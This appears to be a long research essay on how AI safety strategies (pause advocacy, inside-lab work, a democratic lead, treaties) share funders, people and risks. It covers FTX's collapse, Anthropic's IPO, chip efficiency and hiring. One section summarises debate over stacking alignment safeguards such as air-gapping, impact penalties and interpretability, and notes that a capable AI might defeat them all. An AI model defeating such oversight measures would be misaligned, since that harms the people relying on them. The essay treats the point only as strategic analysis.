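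A halt would probably reduce the value of OpenAI and Anthropic and leave the new donors with less money for every other cause they support. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to PauseAI is supporting a campaign that could lower the value of the shares they keep. Somebody who fears extinction might do it anyway, and more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down. But it is easier for employees to give to research, audits or moderate regulation, which may increase public confidence in their companies.

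The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. To run its health programme, it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, which Fortune (2026) describes as a major funder of a community that has sometimes clashed with OpenAI's vision. Coefficient Giving is popular with Anthropic's executives, and Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had "basically no idea" how much money would come from Anthropic's staff, because they are just a lot of individuals.

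### Too few places for the money

In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that new donors will have very different opinions but find only a handful of political groups to give to. Leicht has met donors from both parties. Some want the most capable models kept inside the labs, while others think only public release can make them safe. Some want the government to take over the industry, while others would trust the labs. In Washington, a few advocacy groups with similar tactics dominate AI safety, and Anthropic had few established groups to choose from when it decided to spend money on politics.

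Leicht gives the Great American AI Act as an example of this effect. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of nearly 300 pages that would turn the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and give CAISI more money. In return, it would override many other state laws on AI development. Leading safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, linked overriding state laws to school shootings and did not mention the bill's safety provisions.

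Leicht thinks the groups had understandable reasons. They expect public concern to produce a better bill later, and some of their allies, including child safety campaigners and trade unions, would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models. He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. But he worries that politicians who care about safety will conclude that the safety movement may punish them for trying a new compromise. He doesn't name any politician who was put off.

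Leicht's second example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Public First, a network of political committees connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported Alex Bores, who champions AI safety. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, spent heavily to stop him. Leicht puts spending for Bores at $19 million, but Micah Lasher, the favourite from the beginning, won. According to Leicht, congressional leaders are now encouraging members not to take any position on AI.

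Leicht concludes that concentrated money attracts opposition that can cancel it at a fraction of the cost. If safety money came through many groups, some hawkish and some on the populist left, opponents would find it harder to attack them all as one faction. A single primary is thin evidence for this. Leicht also refers to the crypto industry's Fairshake, which has a reputation for being able to end campaigns its donors dislike, so concentrated spending can sometimes frighten politicians into agreement. He answers that money helps most in getting a politician to care about an issue at all, and that further spending goes into expensive elections that it rarely decides.

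Leicht would accept fights between safety groups in Congress for the sake of variety. He thinks nobody yet knows which policy is best, so a united movement would stake everything on one that may fail even if it becomes law. He says donors who believe in a pause should fund groups that call for one. Someone who thought public fights would discredit the whole cause would favor unity instead.

### One big funder or many?

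A single funder could in principle look at all its grants together and avoid paying for both sides of a conflict, but separate funders can't do that unless they talk to each other.

But a large foundation that tries to represent every view still has one reputation, one set of lawyers and one group of staff who decide which views are plausible. Separate funders can differ on all of these, so one can support a group that another has rejected. Diversity among funders therefore protects unpopular strategies better than diversity within one funder, and halt advocacy most needs that protection. How much it gets depends on whether the funders judge independently. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had meant their foundation's research to serve other donors as well. Sharing research saves newcomers a great deal of work, but it also means that some of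 them will make the same choices. Moskovitz's part in Lightcone Commons is a departure, because his money now also goes through evaluators whom his foundation didn't choose.

Individual donors can correct some of this. Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for somebody giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such a donor will not run into diminishing returns. A small donor who wants a better balance across the field should give everything to what the big funders neglect. In 2026 it became harder to do this through an independently vetted fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well, and that Giving What We Can, which vets funds for donors, will not carry over its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to that fund's successor.

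## How likely are the strategies to fail together?

Donors who make the same choices may also run out of money at the same time, which would hurt strategies that otherwise have little in common. If there is a 20% chance of a shock that defeats every strategy, adding more strategies cannot raise the chance of success above 80%.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the AI safety community lost one of its largest donors within a week. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and supported effective altruism, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's team resigned the same day, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises.

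*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a doctorate at Cambridge on a promised grant of $158,000. The money never came, and he left in February. Grantees who had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because lawyers for the bankrupt FTX wanted donations back to repay its customers. Effective Ventures, a group of effective altruism charities, paid back all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. By 2024 the lawyers had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a forum post on the *FTX Examiner Report*.

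The headline figure overstates how much AI safety lost when FTX collapsed. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times estimate that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, which left about $30 million for the other organisations.

The loss was worse because other funding had shrunk too. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Dustin Moskovitz still owned a lot of Meta stock. Within days of the collapse, Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building (*Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, 2022). The pause covered every kind of AI grant, so a think tank working on chip controls and a group that wanted a halt would both have had to wait.

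Open Philanthropy did limit the damage. It honoured its existing commitments, invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX funding, and lifted the pause early in 2023, though it kept a higher standard for new grants. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* compares the foundation's spending over time with estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and finds little correlation, which suggests that a large foundation can maintain its spending through a bad year. But the wealth estimates may be inaccurate, and the field has grown so much since 2022 that no other donor could quickly replace Coefficient Giving.

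### Wealth that rises with AI

The next wave of donors will hold most of their wealth in shares of AI companies. Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $350 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its valuation reached $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion when the company went public in November. At the offer price of $83 a share, the 80% of their stakes that the founders promised to give away was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

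Someone worried about AI could have reason to hold these shares, because they should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work needs the most money. Some philanthropists call this "mission hedging".

Share prices are a poor guide to danger because they can move much more than the danger does. In early October, investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, and by November some were discussing $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the share price rose on the first day of trading, then fell below $83 within a week.

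It could fall much further. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest stock market debuts and found that more than half of the stocks lost at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell to half their offer price, the founders' promise would be worth $56 billion less, a loss eight times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so their money would arrive too late for a crisis this winter.

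A halt would probably lower the value of these shares, so donors who want a halt have a reason to sell early, as Moskovitz has gradually done with his Meta stock.

Lab money also funds political campaigning. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that lab employees' wealth is funding the organisations that evaluate and oversee the labs. If so, a crash in Anthropic's shares would cut those organisations' budgets as well as those of the company's own safety teams.

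### What if dangerous AI needs fewer chips?

Chip controls, halts and treaties all rely on dangerous AI needing many scarce chips. If it didn't, denying chips to China would achieve little, and inspectors could not find a forbidden project by looking for big data centres.

The assumption still looks right for the most advanced models. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May (Anthropic 2026), partly to buy more computing power, and more than $107 billion in November. Other companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Some of this computing power serves customers rather than training new models, but companies would be unlikely to spend this much if they knew how to stay at the frontier with a few thousand chips. Chinese companies also go to considerable trouble to smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

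However, a halt has to stop everyone from reaching a particular level of capability, which is harder to guarantee because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, it would take 12,500 chips after three years and about 100 after ten, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. A halt would slow the research that improves training methods but probably would not end it. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades.

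The strategy of keeping a democratic lead is less exposed, because American labs can use better methods too and have more chips to run them on. But it is weaker if those extra chips matter less once both countries can build something dangerous.

The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. This could be because Chinese developers need fewer chips or because they are getting around export controls. Better enforcement would help if most of the progress comes from evasion, but much less if it comes from efficiency.

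China might also learn to make enough advanced chips itself. That would defeat the export controls, but a treaty could still work if Beijing let inspectors count the chips. Work inside labs doesn't depend on assumptions about chips, though it would protect people less if hundreds of careless groups could train dangerous models. The effect of better methods would probably build up over years, so campaigners and governments would have some warning, which the FTX grantees did not.

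### One reputation for everyone

FTX also damaged effective altruism's reputation, because Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been the movement's most famous donor. The day after Anthropic's listing, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that it had enriched effective altruists, including some who were "hiding in plain sight". Critics who see one movement behind the labs, donors and think tanks can blame all of them for what one does.

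The strategies do share people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the best-known case for the lead strategy, was on the Future Fund team that resigned. Someone who had accepted an FTX grant for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said in the forum discussion of the resignations that they had warned colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty. They took the money partly because doing so left more of other donors' money for everyone else. That reasoning makes sense for a single grant, but it leaves out the harm to other groups if the donor turns out to be a fraud.

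Another participant suggested that grantees should state their doubts publicly when they accept a grant. As evidence that this could work, they pointed out that MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, apparently without reducing its chances of another grant.

AI safety gained influence despite the FTX scandal. Open Philanthropy says its grantees played a part in several events of 2023, including a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers, Britain's AI Safety Summit, an American executive order, and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks after FTX failed, and public interest in AI probably mattered more to politicians than a crypto fraud. The scandal might have done far more harm if AI had been drawing less attention.

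Journalists began to ask whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy. Open Philanthropy answered that its grantees disagree deeply with one another. That is true, but it would not reassure a critic who objects to one foundation paying for so much of the debate.

### A change of government

The treaty and democratic lead strategies both depend on the White House, so one election can disrupt both. The change of president in January 2025 hurt both, as the official AI talks with China lapsed and the new administration relaxed some of the chip controls. The change had less effect on safety staff at the labs, and California still passed SB 53.

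Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) says the November 2026 midterm elections were a landslide for Democrats sceptical of data centres, and that AI arguably helped to cause it. Investors worried that the Democrats would crack down on the AI boom. Such a Congress would be friendlier to halt campaigners, but it could also slow the data centre construction that supporters of keeping democracies ahead in AI want.

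The table gives rough judgements of how each shock would affect each strategy. It has two rows for a change of government because Congress and the president control different things.

| Shock | Halt advocacy | Inside-lab work | Lead strategy | Treaty strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest donor stops giving | Hurts | Little effect on lab staff; hurts independent partners | Little effect | Hurts unofficial talks |
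| Lab shares crash | Helps, if labs have less to spend on lobbying | Hurts | Hurts | Little effect |
| Dangerous AI needs few chips | Hurts | Hurts somewhat | Hurts | Hurts |
| Scandal among safety donors | Hurts | Hurts | Little effect | Little effect |
| Congress turns against AI companies | Helps | Little effect | Hurts | Little effect |
| A new president abandons existing China policy | Little effect | Little effect | Hurts | Hurts |

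Only the failure of the chip assumption would hurt all four strategies. Even if a major donor suddenly stopped giving, the labs' own safety teams and the government's export controls would remain in place.

### Do the strategies fail in the same hard cases?

Alignment researchers had a similar argument about technical methods. In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, Nardo (2022) proposed combining many methods that nobody fully trusts. For example, developers might keep an AI on a computer with no network connection, penalise it for having large effects on the world, and inspect its internal workings. If each method misses different failures, the combination may catch most of them.

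The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases for roughly the same reasons. If he is right, their failures are correlated, and twenty methods may be hardly better than one. Charlie Steiner made a different objection. He argued that nobody designs a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty reactors that don't work, and that some features would interfere with each other, such as one that needs outside resources and one that seals the system off. Another reader, Vaniver, preferred "defense in depth", in which engineers trust no single defence enough to do without the others.

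Wentworth's comment is only a few sentences long and includes no test of his claim. The claim is plausible for technical methods because they all have to work on the same AI, and a system clever enough to defeat one safeguard may defeat the rest.

The four strategies are likely to fail together in some situations but not in others. If alignment is extremely hard, inside-lab work and the lead strategy are likely to fail together, since a lead is of little use if nobody can make the resulting AI safe. A halt or a treaty is meant for that situation. If governments refuse to cooperate, the halt and the treaty fail together, but a careful lab or a democracy with a long lead might still succeed. Someone who backs one strategy from each pair is therefore protected against either problem, but not against both at once. Even a halt eventually needs researchers to solve alignment.

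Speed is the closest political equivalent to Wentworth's hard cases. If AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months, there would be little time to negotiate a treaty (the INF Treaty took eight years), build a mass movement or test new alignment methods. The leading country might keep its lead but have no time to use it for safety. In 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which gives some hope that governments can move faster when frightened. But such a channel is much easier to agree on than a halt.

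### The call for "uncorrelated bets"

In 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called for funders to make "uncorrelated bets" on AI safety. Its author argues that as money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong projects to missing the right ones. Funders tend to reject projects whose value they can't measure in advance. The author would give small budgets to many grantmakers with different outlooks and judge each project after six to twelve months.

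The author wants projects that differ in their basic assumptions about knowledge and values. Some would strengthen democracy, for example through citizens' assemblies, and others would try to train AI to care about people as well as follow rules. In one experiment the essay cites, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI model. The model trained on their principles was as capable as one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and less biased.

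Funding people with different outlooks can protect funders from a shared intellectual mistake. It does less against the shocks in the table, because those people can still depend on the same donor. The author expects much of the new money to come from Anthropic's stock market listing, so a fall in the company's shares could end the citizens' assemblies and the technical research at the same time. A funder who wants projects that are unlikely to fail together would need to ask what could make each one fail, as well as how its staff think.

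### When one strategy gains as another loses

The best evidence that the strategies hedge each other would be an event that helped one while hurting another. The 2026 midterms may be an example. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4%, and investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value again. If they were reacting to the Democrats' victory, the election improved the prospects for regulation and reduced the wealth of the lab's future donors. But investors were also worried about the industry's debts, and the two effects are hard to separate.

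It is also unclear how export controls affect diplomacy with China, since talks moved forward in 2026 both after Washington loosened its chip rules and after it tightened them.

In 2026, the strategies more often gained ground together. Alarming news about AI brought campaigners more attention, gave lab employees a reason to speak up and led the US and China to resume talks. The technical progress behind that news also made Anthropic's shares more valuable. If AI progress stalled, these gains might fade, but so would much of the danger, so the strategies' joint failure would do little harm.

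It would be far worse if AI kept improving while the incidents stopped only because companies had learned to prevent visible misbehaviour without making their models any safer. Campaigners would lose their audience, diplomats would feel less urgency, and safety staff would find it harder to argue for delay. Supporters of the lead strategy would probably be affected least, since they could still cite competition with China.

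## Do the strategies compete for the same people?

An alarming incident can help campaigners, diplomats and safety teams at the same time, but a person can usually work for only one of them. In a small field, one group can weaken another's strategy just by hiring, even if the two never clash in public.

### How small is the field?

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most recent detailed count. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and campaigning. The total in 2022 was about 400. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training programme MATS, cited growth of about 25% a year in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. At that rate the field would have had nearly 1,400 people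 by autumn 2026.

The compiler of the count estimated each organisation's staff from its website. Adding up the estimates gives about 110 people at frontier labs, 135 at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and 80 at advocacy groups. PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, account for 35 of the 80. Most of the other people counted work at universities, think tanks and research nonprofits.

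The estimates are rough. Someone from a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people told the compiler that it had about 18 technical staff. Someone from a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI. The count includes one organisation twice and leaves out Anthropic's policy staff and academics who study AI safety without calling it that. But even if the true figure were twice as high, many companies would have more staff.

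### Where do new researchers go?

By January 2026, 446 people had completed MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS says about 80% of them now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. Kidd adds that some of the 80% are independent researchers living on grants.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of nine training fellowships, including MATS. It found that a similar share had stayed in the field, most of them at nonprofits. By the author's estimate, about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. These results came from a quick analysis of LinkedIn profiles, and people who have left AI safety may be less likely to mention a fellowship there.

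Only a few graduates seem to end up building more capable AI. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, three said they were working on capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that produces the basic model. Still, one excellent pretraining researcher could speed up a lab more than several ordinary ones.

Labs also help train people who work elsewhere. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as from nonprofits and government. Kidd says that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who used to work at MIRI, has probably done more than any other mentor to help fellows develop new research agendas, but he did not have time to mentor in the next programme. Senior researchers who join a lab can still help the rest of the field if the lab leaves them time.

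### Who pays more, and who is hiring?

Labs pay their safety researchers far more than governments pay the people who test the labs' models.

| Employer | Yearly pay for technical work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 |
| METR | Over $300,000 for most roles, by Kidd's estimate |
| CAISI | $121,785–$197,200 |
| FAR AI, a research nonprofit | $100,000–$170,000, by Kidd's estimate |
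| Anthropic, London | £250,000–£270,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 |

The San Francisco range comes from Anthropic's March job ad, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). A June ad, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), listed a flat $350,000. The London salary comes from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026).

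The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also recruits in London. Its salary range comes from its ad *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September. The job also comes with a pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary, which brings the total for the highest-paid staff to about £167,000, two-thirds of Anthropic's lowest London salary. The American government figures are from *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

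Kidd was guessing about pay at METR and FAR AI, and said FAR AI might have raised its pay since. Neither can offer shares, and shares can make a lab job worth much more than its salary.

Halt campaigners can hardly compete on pay. PauseAI's reported income works out at under $200,000 a year, and Anthropic offers a single alignment researcher nearly twice that. The 2025 count put PauseAI at 20 full-time workers, but it could not have paid 20 normal salaries, so the figure must include volunteers, part-timers or staff with other funding.

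Many junior researchers want these jobs. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish technical safety fellowships in 2026. Experienced people are much harder to find. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues. Kidd says organisations have the money to hire but can't find enough people who meet their standards.

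Labs can also find safety staff among their own engineers. The interviews suggest that labs do this for building safety measures into products, which nobody can learn outside a frontier lab. In late 2026, Anthropic was transferring more engineers to safety work than the 85 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Expanding a safety team this way takes nobody from a think tank or a government.

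Governments have fewer options. NIST advertised a research job at CAISI under a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates." CAISI also brings in guest researchers and works with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. UK AISI says some roles need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK. So a foreign researcher whom Anthropic could hire in London might be ineligible for some AISI jobs.

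### Moves in both directions

Several people have left labs for government or advocacy. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining AISI, and later became the British prime minister's AI adviser. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded ARC, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how advanced AI could go wrong. According to AISI's job ad, its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

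Others have moved into the labs. Karnofsky joined Anthropic after years at Open Philanthropy, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined in 2025. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants for a living, so a lab that hires a senior grantmaker takes a noticeable share of the field's grantmaking experience.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for a safety funder, then at OpenAI, and later promoted the democratic lead strategy. Careers like his make it hard to say which strategy gained a person and which lost one. But a few well-known cases are not enough to show whether more people enter the labs than leave them.

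Pay probably keeps some people at the labs who would otherwise leave. Someone who left Anthropic's London office for AISI would take a pay cut of more than 40%, even at AISI's top salary.

### How much does one person change?

A person's net contribution in a job is the difference between the good they do there and the good that would have happened otherwise. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of good at a lab, and the person hired in her place would do 9. Her net contribution there would be 1. At an advocacy group she would do only 6 units, but the person hired in her place would do 2, so her net contribution would be 4.

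Adding up the output of both jobs gives the same answer. If she joins the lab and the advocacy group hires its next choice, the total is 10 + 2 = 12 units. If she joins the advocacy group and the lab hires its next choice, the total is 6 + 9 = 15. She is better than the next candidate at both jobs, but her advantage is larger at the advocacy group.

The example assumes that both employers would hire somebody else. But organisations that need senior researchers often find nobody good enough. Let p be the chance that the lab would leave the job empty without her. Her expected net contribution at the lab is then:

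10 − 9(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

This is greater than 4 if p is more than a third. A junior researcher competing with hundreds of others should probably assume that p is close to zero, but for a respected senior researcher p could easily be above a third.

The example also leaves out that safety research can speed up a lab's progress. If the lab would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, her joining doesn't change the speed of development. But if the job would have stayed empty, she is responsible for the extra speed as well as the extra safety. Her net contribution is then 10 minus the harm from the extra speed, and the advocacy job is better if that harm exceeds 6. So somebody who joins a lab because she is hard to replace can't also argue that the lab would have moved just as fast without her.

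Finally, she can learn things at a lab that make her more useful elsewhere. Suppose two years there would raise her later output at the advocacy group from 6 units a year to 9, while the person the group would otherwise hire would still produce 2. Over ten years, going straight to the group adds 4 × 10 = 40 units. Starting at the lab adds 1 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 58 if she leaves on schedule, but only 10 if she never leaves. The lab is therefore the better start only if her chance of leaving as planned is more than 62.5%.

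That calculation assumes she has ten years. With only four, both plans add 16 units even if she is certain to leave the lab. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 has much less reason to spend two years preparing for another job.

### Should a safety-minded person join a lab?

Halberstadt argues for joining a lab on the grounds that a worried employee would do things the next candidate would not. The hiring managers add that outsiders can't learn how a company builds safety into its products. A lab salary can also pay for other strategies. An employee who gave PauseAI $50,000 a year would increase its average income by more than a quarter.

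Opponents reply that the worried employee may change less than she expects. The lab decides what she works on and whether to use the results, and her presence may lend the company credibility. They can add that people can now work on the newest models outside the labs. AISI promises its staff access to several companies' models before release, and its red team shares its findings with those companies and officials.

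The two sides would put different numbers into this arithmetic, so it does not settle the question. Someone who thinks current alignment methods will never work on superintelligence might value the lab job at zero or less, however hard it is to fill, while someone who agrees with Alexander about Plan C would value it very highly.

For a junior researcher who is equally suited to working inside or outside the labs, though, the large number of applicants for lab jobs is a reason to work outside. The main reason to start in a lab would be to learn, with a definite plan to leave. An experienced researcher has a better case for joining, because a lab may have nobody else to hire, but she needs to be confident that her work will improve safety more than it speeds up AI development.

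### Which jobs do the strategies compete for?

Most researchers never face the choice in the example, because few would be good at campaigning. A halt campaign needs people who can organise a march, speak to a crowd and keep volunteers interested. Holly Elmore learned these skills in the animal welfare movement, and PauseAI is more likely to lose an organiser to another political cause than to Anthropic. Its supporters can also march at weekends and keep their ordinary jobs. The main direct competition is over well-known insiders, because campaigners value their warnings and labs value their research.

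Competition is strongest for experienced machine-learning researchers. Labs, AISI, CAISI and METR all want them. A treaty would also need them to work out how inspectors could tell what a data centre is training. If the labs hire most of the engineers who understand large training runs, it will be hard to find others to do that work.

The lead and treaty strategies probably also compete for policy specialists. The MATS interviews found that many technically strong candidates did not know how government works and could learn this only through experience, such as an internship in a congressional office. Few people understand both chips and Congress, and one who does might spend the next three years preventing chip smuggling or working on inspections that China would accept. What they learn in either job would be useful in the other, but they can't do both full-time.

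Every strategy needs managers. An organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but it usually wants a head of operations who understands AI safety and has management experience, and few people meet both requirements. A think tank that loses such a person to a lab may be unable to grow, even if it has the money.

Training programmes also influence who is available before any employer makes an offer. Technical fellowships produce thousands of researchers a year, while policy and governance fellowships probably produce a few hundred people. Someone who enters the field worried about extinction, with no fixed plan, will find it much easier to train as a researcher than as an organiser, which helps labs and research nonprofits more than campaigners.

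AI may soon change which people are scarce. Hiring managers told MATS they expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, because AI would do more of the routine work. Kidd thinks people who can manage teams and projects will probably be the most in demand within a year or two. If he is right, labs will increasingly want people who could otherwise run a campaign or a think tank, and will be able to pay them several times as much.

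## How can the strategies be kept from undercutting each other?

When a lab hires someone who could have run a think tank, nobody weighs the gain to one strategy against the loss to the other, because nobody is in charge of both. The same is true of protests, export rules and grants. Halt campaigners, lab employees, policy analysts and donors each decide for themselves, and a group that makes a mistake often bears only part of the damage.

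### Why one mistaken group is enough

Good intentions don't keep strategies from undercutting each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person's misjudgment for it to happen, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, when plenty of other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't.

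Suppose ten groups are considering a harmful step, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. All ten judge correctly 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. In general, with N groups that each have a chance p of misjudging, the chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A public campaign fits this description well. A small group can blockade a lab's offices or urge its safety staff to quit without asking the people who work with that lab, and a legislator who decides that AI safety people are cranks may not change her mind when the protest ends. An export rule fits less well, because only a government can impose one. But an advocate for a new rule needs only a few sympathetic officials, and the people trying to build trust with Chinese scientists have no say in the decision.

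The curse also works in reverse when any one group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. One group may also be able to block a compromise on AI law if a single hostile advertising campaign is enough to scare off its sponsors.

The 65% figure assumes the groups judge independently, but AI safety groups share funders, training programmes and friends. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance that any of them made a mistake would fall to 10%, but all ten would make it together. The model also assumes everyone wants the same thing. A China hawk who doesn't care about a treaty isn't making a mistake by supporting a chip rule that makes a treaty less likely.

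### Different groups for containment and engagement

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes that the people who restrict China's chips and the people who talk to Chinese scientists work for different organisations. The writer thinks controls with "slightly hindered" engagement are better than controls alone, which are better than engagement alone. The paper compares this to nuclear policy, where governments try to stop the spread of bombs while cooperating on reactor safety and waste. The writer is guessing, however, at how slight the hindrance would be.

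In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Anton Leicht calls for more separation among safety groups in Washington too. He writes that outsiders treat the safety movement as a single bloc, so one group's failure hurts all of them. Some groups staked a great deal on SB 1047, and most safety organisations suffered when it failed. Senator Ted Cruz attacked GovAI, a research centre that began in Oxford, by portraying its staff as foreign agents. Leicht would like some groups to ally with unions worried about jobs and others with security officials worried about terrorism, since a group that pleases one may put off the other. He insists that the differences must be real and that groups have to oppose each other in public, even when it hurts, so that one can point to a record of disagreement when another gets into trouble.

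That is hard for groups that share staff and donors. Leicht thinks partisan or specialised groups could raise money outside the usual safety funders, but most don't have that option yet. Some organisations also do both jobs. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which several Chinese researchers signed, and Chinese scientists could easily discover that its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies for chip tracking.

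Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice differences if someone explains them. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) told a general audience that the argument was not a clash between two sides, and separated effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, from a more nationalistic "tech right". That distinction is about as fine as the one between a think tank and a protest group. But a senator who wants to discredit both the think tank and the protest group has no reason to distinguish them.

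Separation may also weaken a movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* relays the view that climate campaigners can use very different tactics because they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. People who want a halt agree on much less with people who want America to build superintelligence first.

### Promises with conditions

An advocate of chip controls could call for keeping them only until China accepts a deal that inspectors can verify. In the model of China's choice, a believable promise to lift the controls on those terms makes signing more attractive. Taking this position also requires the advocate to decide whether she wants a treaty or a permanent lead.

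A halt can also have conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training until development could continue safely. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using today's AI. A lab researcher who hopes to build superintelligence one day could support a temporary halt more easily than a permanent ban.

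Amodei has moved somewhat in this direction. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June 2026 essay as a plan for democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies with export controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that by September he also wanted eventual global agreements, alongside strict limits on chip exports.

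But advocates can't keep a promise about a policy they don't control. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese companies in return for 25% of the revenue. Anyone who had told Chinese colleagues that the export controls would end in exchange for a safety agreement would have seen the president relax them for money instead. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that such conditions mean nothing and that they should wait. Chatham House doubts that the chips provide much leverage, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out of the talks. Congress could make the promise more believable by writing the condition into law, though the hawks who support the controls might then vote against them.

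Conditional promises work better when people control what they are promising. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, used one to collect signatures for a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he explains that some lab employees feared for their careers if they signed. He invited them to email him the words "I'll sign this if N others from my company do" and choose N themselves. Employees control their own signatures, and Tegmark could count the emails.

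### Arguments that hurt allies

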